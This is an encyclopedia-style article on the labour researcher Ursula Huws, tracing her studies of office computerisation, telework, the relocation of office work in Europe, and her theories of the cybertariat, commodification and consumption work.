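# Ursula Huws: a career in research on technology, globalisation and digital work

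## Early research on office technology, women's jobs and telework

Ursula Huws (born 1947) is a Welsh political economist who since the 1970s has studied how computers and telecommunications change jobs, where people do them and who gets them. Ling (2026), in *Braverman and the Long Arc of Labor Process Theory*, calls her a foundational scholar in the field. Historians and labour researchers have returned to the early studies since the 2020 pandemic sent office staff home and delivery and taxi apps revived arguments about casual work.

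### From a publishing union to a Leeds resource centre

Huws came to the subject as an employee. After a degree in art history, she went into publishing in 1970 and worked at Penguin Books until 1973. Most of the evidence for these years is her own recollection, chiefly in *The fading of the collective dream?* (1995), an essay on two decades of research. New graduate editors were poorly paid, earning £750 a year when the average man in a non-manual job earned £1,862. Huws helped to bring the National Union of Journalists into book publishing, where the workforce included freelance proofreaders, indexers and translators working from home. She told Ling that construction workers from the local trades council helped to win union recognition at Penguin by standing on the picket line, which lorry drivers would not cross.

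Around 1973 or 1974, news came from the United States that computers would replace hot-metal typesetting. Typesetters could stop a newspaper within hours, and because day-old papers don't sell, proprietors usually negotiated immediately. If journalists typed their copy into a computer, the typesetters would lose their jobs and the other print unions would lose their strongest ally. A group of activists in the journalists' union, including Huws, sent a member to America to see what had happened there and urged a boycott of the new machines. The machines required a typist's skills, and most people thought of typing as women's work. Looking back, Huws noticed that the group had overlooked this.

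In 1976 Huws moved to Leeds to work for a company that published school books and also ran factories and warehouses. In the ladies' lavatory there she met a young clerk with a bad headache, who blamed "them machines", the terminals on which she processed invoices. Huws raised the matter at a women-only union meeting and learned that management was about to bring word processors into another department. She concluded that the technology would affect tens of thousands of female office workers, not just a few hundred male printers. She wrote for advice to the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science, a group of left-wing scientists whose magazine, the *Hazards Bulletin*, covered occupational health. The society sent her two research papers, one American and one Swedish, and she used their references to build up a file on eyestrain and keyboard work. She also learned from the people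 around the magazine that when work makes people ill, the design of the job is probably the cause, so the employer should change the job rather than the worker. She returned to the subject in the *VDU Hazards Handbook* (1987), whose title uses the term then common for a computer screen.

The Leeds Trade Union and Community Resource and Information Centre opened in 1978, and Huws left publishing to work there full time. Academics, trade unionists and community workers had set it up to provide local working-class groups with research they could act on. In the same year the BBC broadcast *Now the Chips Are Down*, a documentary about computers and job loss, and the *Hazards Bulletin* asked Huws for an article on screens. In its first week the centre received many letters and telephone calls, some from office workers with headaches and eyestrain and others from people who feared for their jobs.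 In *Labour and Technology in Capitalism 4.0*, a 2021 interview with the research collective Into the Black Box, Huws said that she became an "expert" overnight because nobody else had done much research, and that this made it possible to raise money for more.

### Counting women's jobs in West Yorkshire

Some of that money came in 1979 from the Equal Opportunities Commission, the public body responsible for sex equality, for a study of new technology and women's working lives. Huws needed to know which jobs employers were likely to automate and how many women held them. The up-to-date figures didn't show this because they grouped people by industry, putting a typist in an engineering works together with the lathe operators. Earlier research on occupations had added men and women together, which hid the segregation between them. With Quentin Outram's help, Huws used the censuses of population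 and employment from the beginning of the century and a calculator to work out how the occupations, and the proportions of men and women in them, had changed.

Two reports followed, in 1980 and 1982. Their lasting finding was that women's jobs were clustered in the parts of the economy that were then computerising: finance and business services, distribution, public administration and the office side of manufacturing (Huws, Podro and colleagues, 1996, *Teleworking and Gender*, citing the 1982 report).

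Forecasts of the time did not distinguish between jobs exposed to new technology and jobs that would be lost. The plainest forecasts are in *Women and new technology* (1979), a leaflet that Huws wrote with Jude Stoddart for a regional socialist feminist conference. Huws and Stoddart expected fewer jobs for women, higher unemployment overall, and an end to the pattern in which services hired the people whom manufacturing had laid off.

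The forecasts of job losses were wrong, at least at the level of whole economies. Figures reported by Huws and colleagues show that the share of women in work or looking for it across the European Union rose from 46 per cent in 1975 to 56 per cent in 1994, while the share for men fell from 84 to 76 per cent. By 1995 more than three-quarters of employed women worked in services, the sector that had been expected to stop hiring. These averages don't show what happened to particular groups, such as invoice clerks in Leeds, and 30 per cent of employed women worked part-time. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of women's employment.

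In these years Huws wrote up most of her research twice, once for the client and once for a general audience. The best-known popular version is *Your Job in the Eighties* (1982), a guide to new technology for working women, which she wrote in two weeks in 1981. She has since criticised it for dealing only with collective action and implying that a woman acting alone was powerless, at a time when the movements it addressed were already breaking up.

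### Braverman and the meaning of skill

The leaflet also predicted that skilled women would lose the chance to use their skills. That idea owed much to Harry Braverman, an American Marxist and former manual worker, who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers use technology to deskill work by splitting it into simpler, cheaper tasks. For instance, a firm that buys word processors can take typing away from its secretaries and give it to a pool of operators who do nothing else. The operators need less training, so the firm can pay them less and replace them more easily.

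Most academics in Britain who took up Braverman's book studied car plants, but feminists used it differently. Jane Barker and Hazel Downing applied its model to typing and secretarial work in 1980. Huws told Ling that she valued the book first for making office workers visible as workers, and second for exposing technological determinism, the belief that machines develop by their own logic and everyone else must adapt. She faults Braverman for being almost completely blind to race.

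Case studies soon complicated the thesis. Cynthia Cockburn's *Brothers* (1983) in Britain and Ann Game and Rosemary Pringle's *Gender at Work* (1984) in Australia helped lead Huws to see skill as more a social label than a measurable competence. Huws told Ling, for example, that computerisation brought highly paid male print workers to the same kind of keyboard that badly paid women already used in offices, so the difficulty of the machine could hardly explain the difference in wages.

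In some offices, the work became harder. Women had to master new software, often with little training, because their employers regarded the word processor as an improved typewriter. People began to speak of "reskilling", and evening classes in word processing had long waiting lists. Deskilling still described what happened in some occupations, but no longer as a general law. When Huws tried to extend the idea of deskilling to housework, the start of a theory she developed in later books, the men in her socialist economists' group told her that household machines were simply a good thing.

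### Telework and its disputed origins

Telework is paid work that people do away from the employer's premises, linked to it by computers and telecommunications. Homeworking is paid work in the worker's own home, and it includes the old manual trades of sewing, packing and assembly. The two overlap, but a sales representative with a laptop teleworks and may seldom be at home, while a woman who fills envelopes at the kitchen table is a homeworker but not a teleworker. The distinction almost disappears in badly paid work, where Huws and colleagues noted that the same women often did both kinds, typing addresses into a database one week and stuffing envelopes the next.

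Findings about who teleworks depend on how researchers define telework. The Register's *Male teleworkers do it all over the place* (1999) reported a study from the Institute for Employment Studies in which almost 70 per cent of teleworkers were male professionals in mid-career, which evidently surprised the researchers. They had counted anyone who worked from home at least one day a week, a definition that includes managers who spend the other four days in the office. In a British survey of 1992–93 that Huws had worked on, women made up 96 per cent of the teleworkers doing data entry, and those workers spent 93 per cent of their time at home.

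Huws may well have arrived at the English word "telework" independently and helped to spread it in Britain, but there is no good evidence that she was the first to use it. She says she adopted "teleworking" while researching the subject in the early 1980s, as her own clumsy translation of the French *télétravail*. Jack Nilles, working in California in the 1970s, had already studied how far telecommunications could replace the journey to work. Histories of the subject usually credit him with coining "telecommuting" in 1973, and often "telework" as well. The title of the main report on Huws's research, in 1984, referred to "new homeworkers", and "telework" did not appear on the cover of one of her books until 1990.

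Huws told Into the Black Box that she did "the first study" of teleworking in 1980–81. Huws and colleagues date her survey to 1981 and its publication to 1984, and list two earlier publications, by Margrethe Olson in the United States (1981) and Elsbeth Monod in France (1982). Nilles had studied telework before all three, but he looked at transport rather than working conditions. Huws was therefore the first in Britain, and one of several women who began studying how teleworkers were faring at about the same time.

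### *The New Homeworkers* and the government's survey

*The New Homeworkers* (1984) investigated the 1979 leaflet's question of how much women would gain from computer jobs at home if they remained isolated, badly paid and outside the unions. The historian Helen McCarthy gives the fullest independent account of the study in *Flexible Workers* (2022). Huws gathered answers from 78 people, most of them married women with children under five who worked in the computer industry. They were skilled and experienced, yet earned less than similarly qualified colleagues on site and had little hope of promotion. Over half were self-employed and could not predict how much work would come in. Three-quarters said childcare was their main reason for working at home. Isolation was the chief drawback for 60 per cent, and nearly a third complained of unsocial hours and of work spilling into family life. Only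 35 per cent stated a clear preference for working from home.

A sample of 78, weighted towards programmers, cannot show how common such conditions were, and it leaves out most of the typists and data-entry clerks. *Making the best of a bad job* (Pugh, 1990) later partly filled the second gap. In its survey of employers of secretarial and clerical homeworkers, pay and conditions appeared better than in other homeworking trades, though the workers had little control over their employment. After interviews with 30 homeworkers in these jobs, however, Pugh judged their conditions as unsatisfactory as those of many other homeworkers. Most of those interviewed had found working at home the best option open to them after becoming mothers.

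Huws had done the study for the Equal Opportunities Commission, which declined to publish it. She suspects political pressure, but McCarthy, who reports her suspicion, does not confirm it. The Low Pay Unit, a campaigning group, published the study instead. In the same year it published *Sweated Labour*, in which Huws and Liz Bisset examined garment workers and computer workers together. They found that pay and tasks differed widely, but that nearly all the women in both groups worked at home because their domestic commitments kept them from going out to work.

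Ministers preferred the findings of Catherine Hakim, principal research officer at the Department of Employment, who had commissioned interviews with about two thousand people in 1981. The sample came from the official Labour Force Survey, which Hakim argued made her results more reliable than the small studies campaigners used. In her full report of 1987 she estimated a home-based workforce of 658,250, most of them in white-collar jobs, better qualified than average and content with their work. Only 58,750, or 9 per cent, were manufacturing homeworkers, and even among manual homeworkers 89 per cent said they were satisfied.

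The critics replied that the answer depended on whom Hakim had counted. Her category included childminders and many of the self-employed, which brought in large numbers of men and left pieceworkers as a small share of the total. The economist Swasti Mitter argued that the survey also missed women paid cash in hand in the clothing trade, who had good reason not to declare their work to an official interviewer. Estimates differed widely, and in 1978 the Labour MP Jack Ashley had put the number of homeworkers at no less than a quarter of a million. Homeworkers' satisfaction was also open to question. A Conservative MP, Michael Colvin, had suggested to Hakim in 1981 that they might put up with an injustice rather than have no work.

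Both objections are sound, but neither provides a better total, and the campaigners had largely stopped trying to produce one. McCarthy makes the more damaging point that Hakim's summary was more positive than her own data. Only a quarter of those surveyed thought conditions for homeworkers were satisfactory, and 40 per cent wanted some change in the law.

The government, however, relied on the summary. The Health and Safety Commission considered it alongside *Sweated Labour* in 1987 and saw no need for legislation. A memo to its members attributed teleworkers' headaches, eyestrain and depression mainly to "family circumstances", the reverse of the principle Huws had learned from the *Hazards Bulletin*. According to Hansard, when an MP asked about homeworkers' pay, the minister Peter Bottomley gave a median of 180p an hour from a 1981 survey of people working at home. Another MP had read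 out a letter in 1982 from a woman who knitted sweaters for about 10p an hour. Both figures can be right, because a median for everyone who works at home shows very little about the worst paid. Ministers were still referring questioners to Hakim's report in November 1990, when its data were nine years old (Hansard 1990).

### Men and women in the same job

In nearly all the early research on telework, including Huws's, the women were mostly clerks and programmers and the men mostly managers and engineers, so researchers could not tell whether the women fared worse because of their sex or because of their jobs. Huws and colleagues designed *Teleworking and Gender* to separate these two explanations. They studied translation, the one sizeable teleworking occupation that men and women shared equally, and sent questionnaires to 250 men and 250 women on the books of Wordbank, a British translation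 company. They received 188 replies, 100 of them from women, and interviewed nine more teleworkers in person.

Many of the expected differences between men and women shrank when occupation was held constant. Just over half of each sex named freelance work at home as their ideal, and more than three-quarters of each had a separate room to work in. Forty per cent of the men and 44 per cent of the women thought they would earn more outside the home. The team concluded that much of what is taken for a natural difference between men and women at work comes from their situations. This conclusion went against Hakim, who had by then left the civil service and was attributing women's position in the labour market to their different orientation to work and family.

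The remaining differences mostly concerned the household. Children were the main interruption for more than three times as many women as men, and nearly half the women named isolation as a drawback, compared with nearly a third of the men. Half the men had another adult financially dependent on them, compared with 13 per cent of the women. The sample was limited, since only 38 per cent of those approached replied and almost two-thirds of respondents lived in Britain. The team also acknowledged that men who choose a modestly paid freelance trade may not resemble other men.

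The disappointment that men and women most clearly shared was one the team named the "autonomy paradox". The translators had chosen freelance work to control their own time, but found that their hours depended on clients' deadlines. A fifth worked fifty hours a week or more. Two-thirds had periods with no work, which they could not enjoy as leisure because they did not know when the next job would come, and 30 per cent of the men and 39 per cent of the women suffered financial hardship as a result. One Dutch translator reported that most agencies paid 20 cents a word, half the rate her professional society advised.

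## Analytica, European research projects and university posts

Huws shared the translators' worry about the next commission, having worked for herself since the early 1980s. By 1982 she had moved from Leeds to London and was living on commissioned research. She told Ling that she went about twenty years without an academic job. Sometimes, she said, being called a Marxist was enough to rule her out, as was being called a feminist in places that accepted Marxists. She also said that sociologists who used Braverman had made his ideas abstract and apolitical once Marxism went out of fashion under Margaret Thatcher, some of them for the sake of their careers.

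Nobody else has confirmed these reasons. The twenty years match the period from her graduation in 1970 to 1990, when she became a senior lecturer at the University of North London, according to a bookseller's biography, AbeBooks' *Ursula Huws*. But she spent roughly half of that period in jobs in publishing and at the Leeds centre, so she probably worked as a freelance without a university post for eight or nine years.

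Freelance work restricted what Huws could write. In *The fading of the collective dream?*, she recalls that clients often dictated both method and style in their briefs, and that researchers who had once shared their findings began to guard them. She wanted to share hers too, but felt exploited when others used them without payment or credit, and realised that she could not both share them freely and expect to be paid or credited. In 1982 she and an editor at Pluto Press discussed a book on the casualisation of employment, meaning the replacement of secure jobs with temporary or subcontracted ones. The editor told her that "casualisation" was not a word. Later in the decade she developed repetitive strain injury while writing about the condition for the London Hazards Centre.

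In these years Huws began to research the movement of office work between countries, which became the subject of her later European projects. Her telework research had shown her that computers could move office work as well as change it. She thought service companies might move work abroad in the next two decades, as manufacturers had moved production to poorer countries in the 1960s and 1970s. With leads from 9 to 5, an American organisation of office workers, she collected examples of companies in North America, Europe and Australia that sent information processing, such as data entry, offshore. The University of Hertfordshire lists a 1985 piece by her on the subject, *The Global Office*. She never found the money to study it systematically, but she used the material when she helped to set up City Centre, an advice centre for office workers in the City of London, and Women Working Worldwide,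 which linked women workers in different countries.

### Analytica and the university posts

Analytica Social and Economic Research is Huws's own consultancy. Her author page at Monthly Review names her as its founder, but none of the short biographies from publishers and journals gives a founding date. Much of her research has been for public bodies, and transform! europe's *Ursula Huws* mentions many reports for national governments and international organisations. The consultancy continued after she became a professor, and the journal ephemera lists her as both director of Analytica and professor at London Metropolitan University.

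After North London, Huws became an associate fellow of the Institute for Employment Studies, a research charity near Brighton, in 1996. The Academy of Social Sciences elected her a fellow in 2004, and London Metropolitan University made her professor of international labour studies in 2005. She completed her doctorate there in 2009. From 2011 to 2020 she was professor of labour and globalisation at the University of Hertfordshire, where she also ran surveys of platform work. She retired from academic employment in February 2021 and is now director of Analytica, though her Hertfordshire title still appears on several websites, including Monthly Review's.

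### EMERGENCE and the "death of distance"

By the late 1990s, writers on the "new economy" were announcing the "death of distance", reasoning that if information could go anywhere instantly, people could do office work anywhere. Optimists expected new jobs in neglected regions, while pessimists expected Europe and North America to lose much of their work to countries with lower wages. Hardly anyone had measured what employers were doing. The closest thing to a count of offshore data entry and software work was a 1996 American survey, which found that more than 100 of the 500 largest US firms bought software services from India.

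From the Institute for Employment Studies, Huws directed EMERGENCE (2000–2002), a project that set out to fill this gap. The European Commission paid for most of it. The partners came from Britain, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Sweden, with associates in Australia and Canada, and subcontractors covered several other countries. Huws edited the final report, *When Work Takes Flight* (2003).

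The team studied eWork, which it defined as any work that involves processing digital information and reaches a distant employer or business client over a telecommunications link. This is wider than telework as usually understood. It includes a programmer working at home, but also a bank's back office in another region and a separate company that keeps the bank's accounts. The wider definition mattered because earlier surveys had concentrated on people working at home and so provided little information about whole departments that moved.

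In 2000, interviewers telephoned 7,268 workplaces with 50 or more employees in the fifteen countries then in the European Union and in Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic. They asked about seven functions, including customer service, data processing and software. Huws and O'Regan published the first results in *eWork in Europe* (2001). A workplace could use several arrangements at once, so the shares below overlap.

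| Arrangement | Share of workplaces (%) |
|---|---|
| Any eWork | 49.0 |
| Electronic outsourcing within the same region | 34.5 |
| Electronic outsourcing to another region of the same country | 18.3 |
| Electronic outsourcing to a company abroad | 5.3 |
| Own back office in another region | 6.8 |
| Employees who work from several places | 9.9 |
| Employees who work only at home | 1.4 |

Much less work moved abroad than either side had expected. Only about one workplace in twenty bought services electronically from a company in another country, and moves within Europe heavily outnumbered those to India or the Caribbean. Employers did use the technology to outsource work, but mostly to nearby firms.

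The survey figures have limits that the press sometimes ignored. Personnel Today's *E-work is on the rise in Europe, claims report* stated that 27 million of Europe's 55 million organisations already practised eWork. That number applies the survey's 49 per cent to all organisations, although the survey excluded workplaces with fewer than 50 staff and eWork was less common among small employers. The 5.3 per cent is a share of workplaces rather than jobs, so a company that sent two thousand posts abroad counted the same as one that hired a single foreign programmer. It also excludes a firm's own offices in other countries.

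Employers who had gone outside their region for a service cited technical expertise more often than low cost, by 23 per cent of reasons to 13. They hardly mentioned time zones, a popular explanation for the success of Indian suppliers. Managers may prefer to talk about expertise, and in software the two motives are hard to separate, since a company that went to India for skilled programmers usually paid them less as well. In data processing, however, low cost was the most common reason, at 22.5 per cent, so the work that Huws had begun to track in the 1980s fitted the pessimists' account better than most office work did.

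The team also estimated that about nine million people in the European Union worked individually, away from an office, in 2000. Only 810,000 of them were employees who worked entirely at home. These numbers are rough because only Britain had suitable labour force data, and the team had to assume that British patterns held elsewhere. However, a separate population survey produced almost the same total for 1999.

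Of the employers with staff who worked only at home, 31 per cent had no women among those staff, while 30 per cent had a home-based staff that was more than three-quarters women. The team thought differences between occupations might explain the split. This explanation agrees with the earlier studies of British teleworkers, although the European figures are based on only 154 cases.

### What happened when work moved

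In 2001 the EMERGENCE researchers carried out 62 company studies because a survey of employers could not show how a relocation unfolded. The studies covered 54 relocations, of which 24 crossed a national border, including eight to another continent. The Institute for Employment Studies published the studies as *Jobs on the Move*.

Only some of the moves fitted the popular picture of a company closing an office in one country and opening a cheaper one in another. Many were part of a larger reorganisation in which a group merged several national offices into one. Others added staff in a new place without cutting any in the old one, and sometimes a company only wanted to outsource a task and the change of place was incidental. The same technology therefore concentrated work in some cases and spread it out in others.

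Most companies still thought regular face-to-face meetings essential, and managers and specialists had to travel to set up new sites and train the staff. This favoured young workers without children over people with caring duties, contrary to the old promise that telework would bring jobs to people who could not leave home. In the Indian cases, programmers changed jobs so often that companies had to offer them more interesting projects as well as routine coding to keep them. At one European software firm, which the researchers called Crownsoft, a workers' representative worried that the company was training its own competitor by handing whole projects to subsidiaries in Central and Eastern Europe.

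Places that gained work could not count on keeping it. To move a task, a company usually had to standardise it, write down what experienced staff knew and put the records into a shared computer system, which made the next move easier. Data entry might go to a second country when wages rose in the first. Call centres crowded into the same cities until they were competing for the same operators, and some then left for rural areas where people had fewer other jobs to choose from. For the workers concerned, this finding probably matters more than the finding that only a small share of employers outsourced abroad in 2000.

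Employment rules and habits also affected the terms on which people worked. Huws and the team found that employers in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands more often trusted permanent staff to work away from the office, while those in Britain and Ireland were more likely to use freelances and agency workers. Firms in Italy, Spain and Greece outsourced a great deal, but mostly to small companies and individuals in their own country. The team acknowledged that its explanations for these patterns were partly speculative, but the differences are evidence against the idea that technology was pushing every country towards one way of organising office work.

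### WORKS and the quality of jobs

WORKS (Work Organisation Restructuring in the Knowledge Society) followed between 2005 and 2009 and covered factories and public services as well as offices. Its researchers studied what happened to jobs when companies restructured their value chains. A value chain is the sequence of activities, often spread over several firms and countries, that produces and delivers a good or service. A shirt, for example, may pass from a designer in Belgium to a factory in Hungary and a warehouse in Germany, each with a different employer.

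The European Commission again funded the project, and the university at Leuven in Belgium coordinated it, according to the EU's research database CORDIS. Huws compiled the literature review that guided the fieldwork and was lead author of *Value chain restructuring in Europe in a global economy* (2009), one of eleven thematic reports. According to another, *Impact of restructuring on health and safety and quality of work life* (Di Nunzio, Hohnen and colleagues, 2009), seventeen institutes in fourteen countries produced 58 studies of organisations in clothing, food, information technology, public administration, and the post and railways. They also produced 30 studies of particular occupations, for which they interviewed 246 people, from clothing designers to warehouse workers.

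Ramioul (2008) summarised the results from Leuven in *Work organisation and restructuring in the knowledge society*. Companies and public bodies were handing more of their computing, logistics and customer service to specialist firms, which made value chains longer. Some companies, however, brought work back in-house to keep control of it. One Hungarian software firm had won business from its Austrian parent because its salaries were low. When the parent found cheaper places, the firm had to take on more complex development and pass routine tasks to countries such as Romania.

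Outsourcing also divided workforces, so that people who had once had the same contract now had different employers and conditions. Jobs that moved came under the rules of their new location. The least secure work was at the bottom of the chain, but even people whose contracts had not changed told interviewers that they felt insecure. Ramioul also described a sharp increase in offshoring and outsourcing, which suggests that the percentage rose after EMERGENCE recorded its low figure, although case studies cannot provide a later figure for comparison.

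The project's statistics showed that jobs in the fifteen older EU countries became on average less complex and more routine between 1995 and 2005, and that the pace of work rose. This was discouraging for anyone who expected a "knowledge society" to bring more skilled work, and it looks like the deskilling that Braverman had predicted. However, the averages do not show that outsourcing was the cause, and overall job satisfaction did not fall in most countries. In one exception to the trend, a Belgian clothing company sent nearly all its production abroad but moved its experienced stitchers into design work, which gave them more complex and interesting jobs.

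The interviews and the statistics also differ on what was speeding work up. Pressure from customers was a large part of the explanation in the case studies, but in the survey data machines and production targets set the faster pace, and direct demands from customers became less important after 2000. The case studies may differ because the researchers had looked for the kinds of work that companies were most actively restructuring.

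Huws used the WORKS results in *Expression and expropriation* (2010), an article in which she argued that creative workers such as designers help companies to restructure and then suffer from it themselves. The clothing studies offer some support for this. Designers who had once worked to two seasons a year sometimes had to produce new collections every month, and the pressure for constant novelty left them less room to be creative.

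### A research network and a journal

At Hertfordshire, Huws directed the research network Dynamics of Virtual Work (officially COST Action IS1202), according to transform! europe. COST is a European programme that pays for researchers to meet and exchange work but not for the research itself, so the network produced no survey or case studies like those of EMERGENCE and WORKS. Huws edits a book series of the same name with the sociologist Rosalind Gill.

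She had founded the journal *Work Organisation, Labour and Globalisation* in 2006, while WORKS was under way, and AbeBooks says she still edits it. The peer-reviewed journal, published by Pluto Journals, publishes research on how the international division of labour is changing and how this affects workers. Huws's writing from the journal's early years covers many of the same subjects as the two European projects: call centres, creative work, trade unions' responses to outsourcing, and the multinational companies that take over public services. In 2011 she published *Passing the buck*, on corporate restructuring and "the casualisation of employment", a subject she had already been writing about in 1982, when the editor at Pluto Press did not recognise "casualisation" as a word.

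## The main books: class, commodification and automation

While Huws was running studies of where office work moved, she also wrote essays on what the changes meant for class, the household and the future of work. *The Making of a Cybertariat* (2003) collects those she had written since 1978, and *Labor in the Global Digital Economy* (2014) contains essays from 2006 to 2013. *Labour in Contemporary Capitalism: What Next?* (2019) brings decades of her research together in one framework.

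### Six tests of class

"Cybertariat" joins "cyber" to "proletariat", Marx's word for people who own no means of production and live by selling their labour. Huws uses it for a possible new working class of people who process information with digital technology. *The Making of a cybertariat?* (2001), the essay that gave the first book its title, appeared in the yearbook *Socialist Register*. In it Huws complained of a "muddle" about where office workers belong in the class structure, and offered six ways to place them: by the function of their work for capital, their occupation, their ownership of the means of production, their place in the social division of labour, their income and their status.

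Suppose a woman in Leeds answers calls about lost bank cards for a company that runs the bank's telephone service under contract. The company sells her work to the bank at a profit, so her function for capital is to earn money for the contractor. If the bank employed her directly, the same work would be one of its overheads. By occupation she is a customer-service agent who handles routine enquiries and passes difficult ones to a specialist. She owns none of the software or customer records she uses and depends on her wage.

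The woman's place in the social division of labour includes what she does at home. She may work evenings because she looks after children during the day, and employers may regard patience with angry callers as something women have naturally and needn't be paid extra for. In a later paper, *Eating us out of house and home*, Huws pointed to decades of feminist research linking the division of housework between men and women to their segregation into different jobs. The fifth test is income, which determines what the woman can buy compared with other people. The sixth is status, and her neighbours may consider an office job a step up from a better-paid factory job.

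The first three tests put her in the working class, but income and status depend on where she lives. The publisher's summary of the 2003 book describes computer operators in India who processed medical transcriptions for American doctors. They earned an eighth of what operators in the United States would have earned, but four times an Indian schoolteacher's salary. An American operator who lost work to them might think of them as cheap labour, though they were well off at home. Both groups sold the same kind of work and owned none of the equipment, but they had little reason to see themselves as one class.

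Huws concluded only that a cybertariat was "in the making". She thought its members shared a position but would not always recognise it. The title *The Making of a Cybertariat* echoes E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), in which class is something people form over time as they discover common interests.

The 2014 book is subtitled *The Cybertariat Comes of Age*. In *iCapitalism and the Cybertariat*, an essay adapted from the book's introduction, Huws divided the years since 1945 into four periods. Until 1973, skilled white men in rich countries could expect a permanent job with a pension, and other workers could at least aspire to one. From the mid-1970s, employers hired more women and migrants for low-paid jobs and moved factories abroad. After 1989, deregulation and cheap telecommunications let them move office work abroad too. In the fourth period, after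 the financial crisis of 2007–08, young people took it for granted that work would be insecure and have no clear boundaries. They competed with similarly qualified people all over the world, whom employers could reach by moving the job or hiring migrants.

This argument concerns shared conditions and provides little evidence of shared consciousness. The essay also contains a good reason to doubt that the cybertariat is a single class. Huws observed that companies need some skilled and creative workers to be loyal and inventive, which gives those workers bargaining power even as others lose it. Because the term covers both sought-after software designers and data-entry clerks, it is of little use in predicting what either group is likely to do.

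By 2021 Huws herself was more cautious. When Into the Black Box asked whether platform workers, who find paid tasks through an app or website, belonged to the cybertariat or needed a new name, she replied that it was "always dangerous" to group workers into broad categories. Employers keep changing how people work, and each change creates new conflicts between groups of workers as well as new grounds for alliance. She preferred to ask about workers' objective position, such as what they produce, who profits from it and which other workers in the same value chain could help them bargain. She also wanted to ask how they see themselves, and how ethnicity, parenthood and their interests as consumers affect that view.

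In the same interview, she applied the method to the pandemic. She distinguished "footloose" delivery and warehouse workers, "fixed" workers in places such as hospitals and factories, and "fractured" workers who do some or all of their work at home. Their jobs and contracts have little in common, but employers increasingly track all three groups digitally, so she thought they might campaign together for digital rights.

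Huws also rejects "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that workers who disagree with a theorist about what is good for them have misunderstood their own interests. She told Ling that male researchers had once applied it to women who named sexual assault as a central workplace issue. A Brazilian colleague had found that many platform workers, including black women, were ambivalent about becoming employees. Huws thought they had historical reasons to mistrust anyone who promised them membership of the working class on the same terms as white men. If she is right, a shared economic position may never produce the common identity that the term "cybertariat" suggests.

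### Housework and the Lucas plan

Huws's account of class rests on an older theory of how capitalism grows through commodification, which turns activities once done unpaid or as a public service into something sold for profit. She began working on commodification by studying housework. At a workshop in 1978, her fellow socialist economists brushed aside her argument that washing machines create extra domestic labour. She recalls that feminists were not listening either. Some wanted wages for housework and others wanted public nurseries and other services to take it over, but neither group had much to say about the machines.

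Huws thought that a plan much of the left admired also overlooked women. In the 1970s the shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer of military equipment, proposed that the company make socially useful products such as kidney machines instead. Huws told Ling that hardly anyone had consulted the women on the shop floor, who would have had the same bad jobs whatever the factory made. One group of women at the Burnley factory was so angry at union officials' sexism that it formed a breakaway union.

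Mike Cooley, the engineer who led the campaign, later worked on alternative technology for the Greater London Council. Huws recalls a meeting in the early 1980s where someone asked what would happen to skilled machinists whose machines were becoming obsolete. Cooley said they could go to Vietnam and train people there. When Huws objected that Vietnam needed the technology of the 1980s, not the 1960s, the audience booed her. She was arguing that employers had no reason to retrain well-paid, unionised men for new machines when they could hire women or black workers for much less.

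The story comes from Huws herself, and one remark at a meeting is not enough to judge the whole plan. Cooley was also a well-known critic of machines that took away workers' skills. But Huws's criticism holds even if she misremembers the remark. The stewards had asked what a machine was for, and she wanted them to also ask who would operate it and what other work it would create.

### How an unpaid task becomes a product

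In the 2001 essay, Huws describes capitalism as a constant search for new things to sell and new people to buy them. When existing markets fill up and profits fall, companies look for activities that people still do for themselves, such as laundry, to turn into products.

At first, a household that can afford it pays someone else to do the washing. The work hardly changes, and the market stays small, because few people can pay a laundress as much as they earn themselves in the same time. Then a manufacturer starts selling washing machines. Factories can make them more and more cheaply, so the market grows, creating more jobs in making, selling, delivering and repairing them. The household does its own washing again, but it also has to choose and pay for the machine, buy detergent and wait in for the engineer. To pay for all this, its members need more paid work, which leaves them less time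 at home and makes the next labour-saving product more attractive. Anyone who tries to do without a machine finds that the rest of society now assumes everyone owns one.

Huws calls the unpaid effort of obtaining and using goods and services "consumption work". Companies add to it when they hand customers tasks they used to pay staff to do, such as scanning groceries, printing boarding passes or assembling furniture. She told The Independent that people now do some of their grandparents' chores for fun, such as gardening and making bread. In *iCapitalism and the Cybertariat* she presents "consumption work" as her own term, but in a 2019 article she credits Batya Weinbaum and Amy Bridges with identifying it in 1976.

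In the 2014 book Huws extended the theory to four fields in which she thought commodification was reaching maturity: biology, art and culture, public services and "sociality" (ordinary contact between people). She left biology, which included the use of DNA to make drugs, to other researchers. She argued that companies such as Amazon and Apple sold books and music partly to make their devices more attractive. They cared about the size of the catalogue, not the profit on any one title, so most writers and musicians lost bargaining power while a few stars did well.

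Her evidence on sociality is weaker. She describes a London bus full of people on their phones and ignoring one another, and argues that telephone companies and advertisers profit while conversation gets worse. The profits are easy to document, but her evidence that conversation has declined is a few scenes she happened to observe. She also doesn't consider people who would have had no contact at all without a phone call.

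Huws (2019), in *The Hassle of Housework*, reports that the public sector employed nearly 30 per cent of British workers in 1977 and less than 20 per cent in 2012. By 2008 private companies doing outsourced public work employed more than 1.2 million people, over twice as many as in 1996. She calls the fall in public employment a major "recommodification", meaning that services the welfare state had taken out of the market were returned to it. This is only partly right, because the public sector of 1977 included nationalised industries such as steel and telephones, which had always charged their customers. The growth of outsourcing is better evidence for her claim.

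### Six kinds of labour

*The Hassle of Housework* also contains the most developed version of the theory, a classification that Huws had set out in the 2019 book. It covers social reproduction (the housework, care and upbringing that keep people alive and able to work) as well as the rest of the economy. Huws illustrates it with a baby's nappies. Rohini Hensman, an independent scholar whose endorsement appears on the publisher's page for the book, called the classification "very useful".

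| Kind of labour | Example | Paid? | Profit for a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence labour | A parent changes the nappy | No | No |
| Servant labour | The family's nanny changes it | Yes | No |
| Capitalist service labour | A worker in a private nursery changes it | Yes | Yes |
| Public service labour | A worker in a state nursery changes it | Yes | No |
| Capitalist production labour | A factory worker makes the nappy | Yes | Yes |
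| Consumption work | A parent scans the nappies at a self-service checkout and carries them home | No | Indirectly |

The classification shows how the same task can move from one kind of labour to another. If a council closes its nursery, parents may have to look after their children themselves, and public service labour becomes subsistence labour. If a mother takes a job and hires a nanny, subsistence labour becomes servant labour. Official statistics record only the paid kinds, so they can show jobs appearing or disappearing even when the amount of childcare stays the same. One person may do several kinds of labour in a day.

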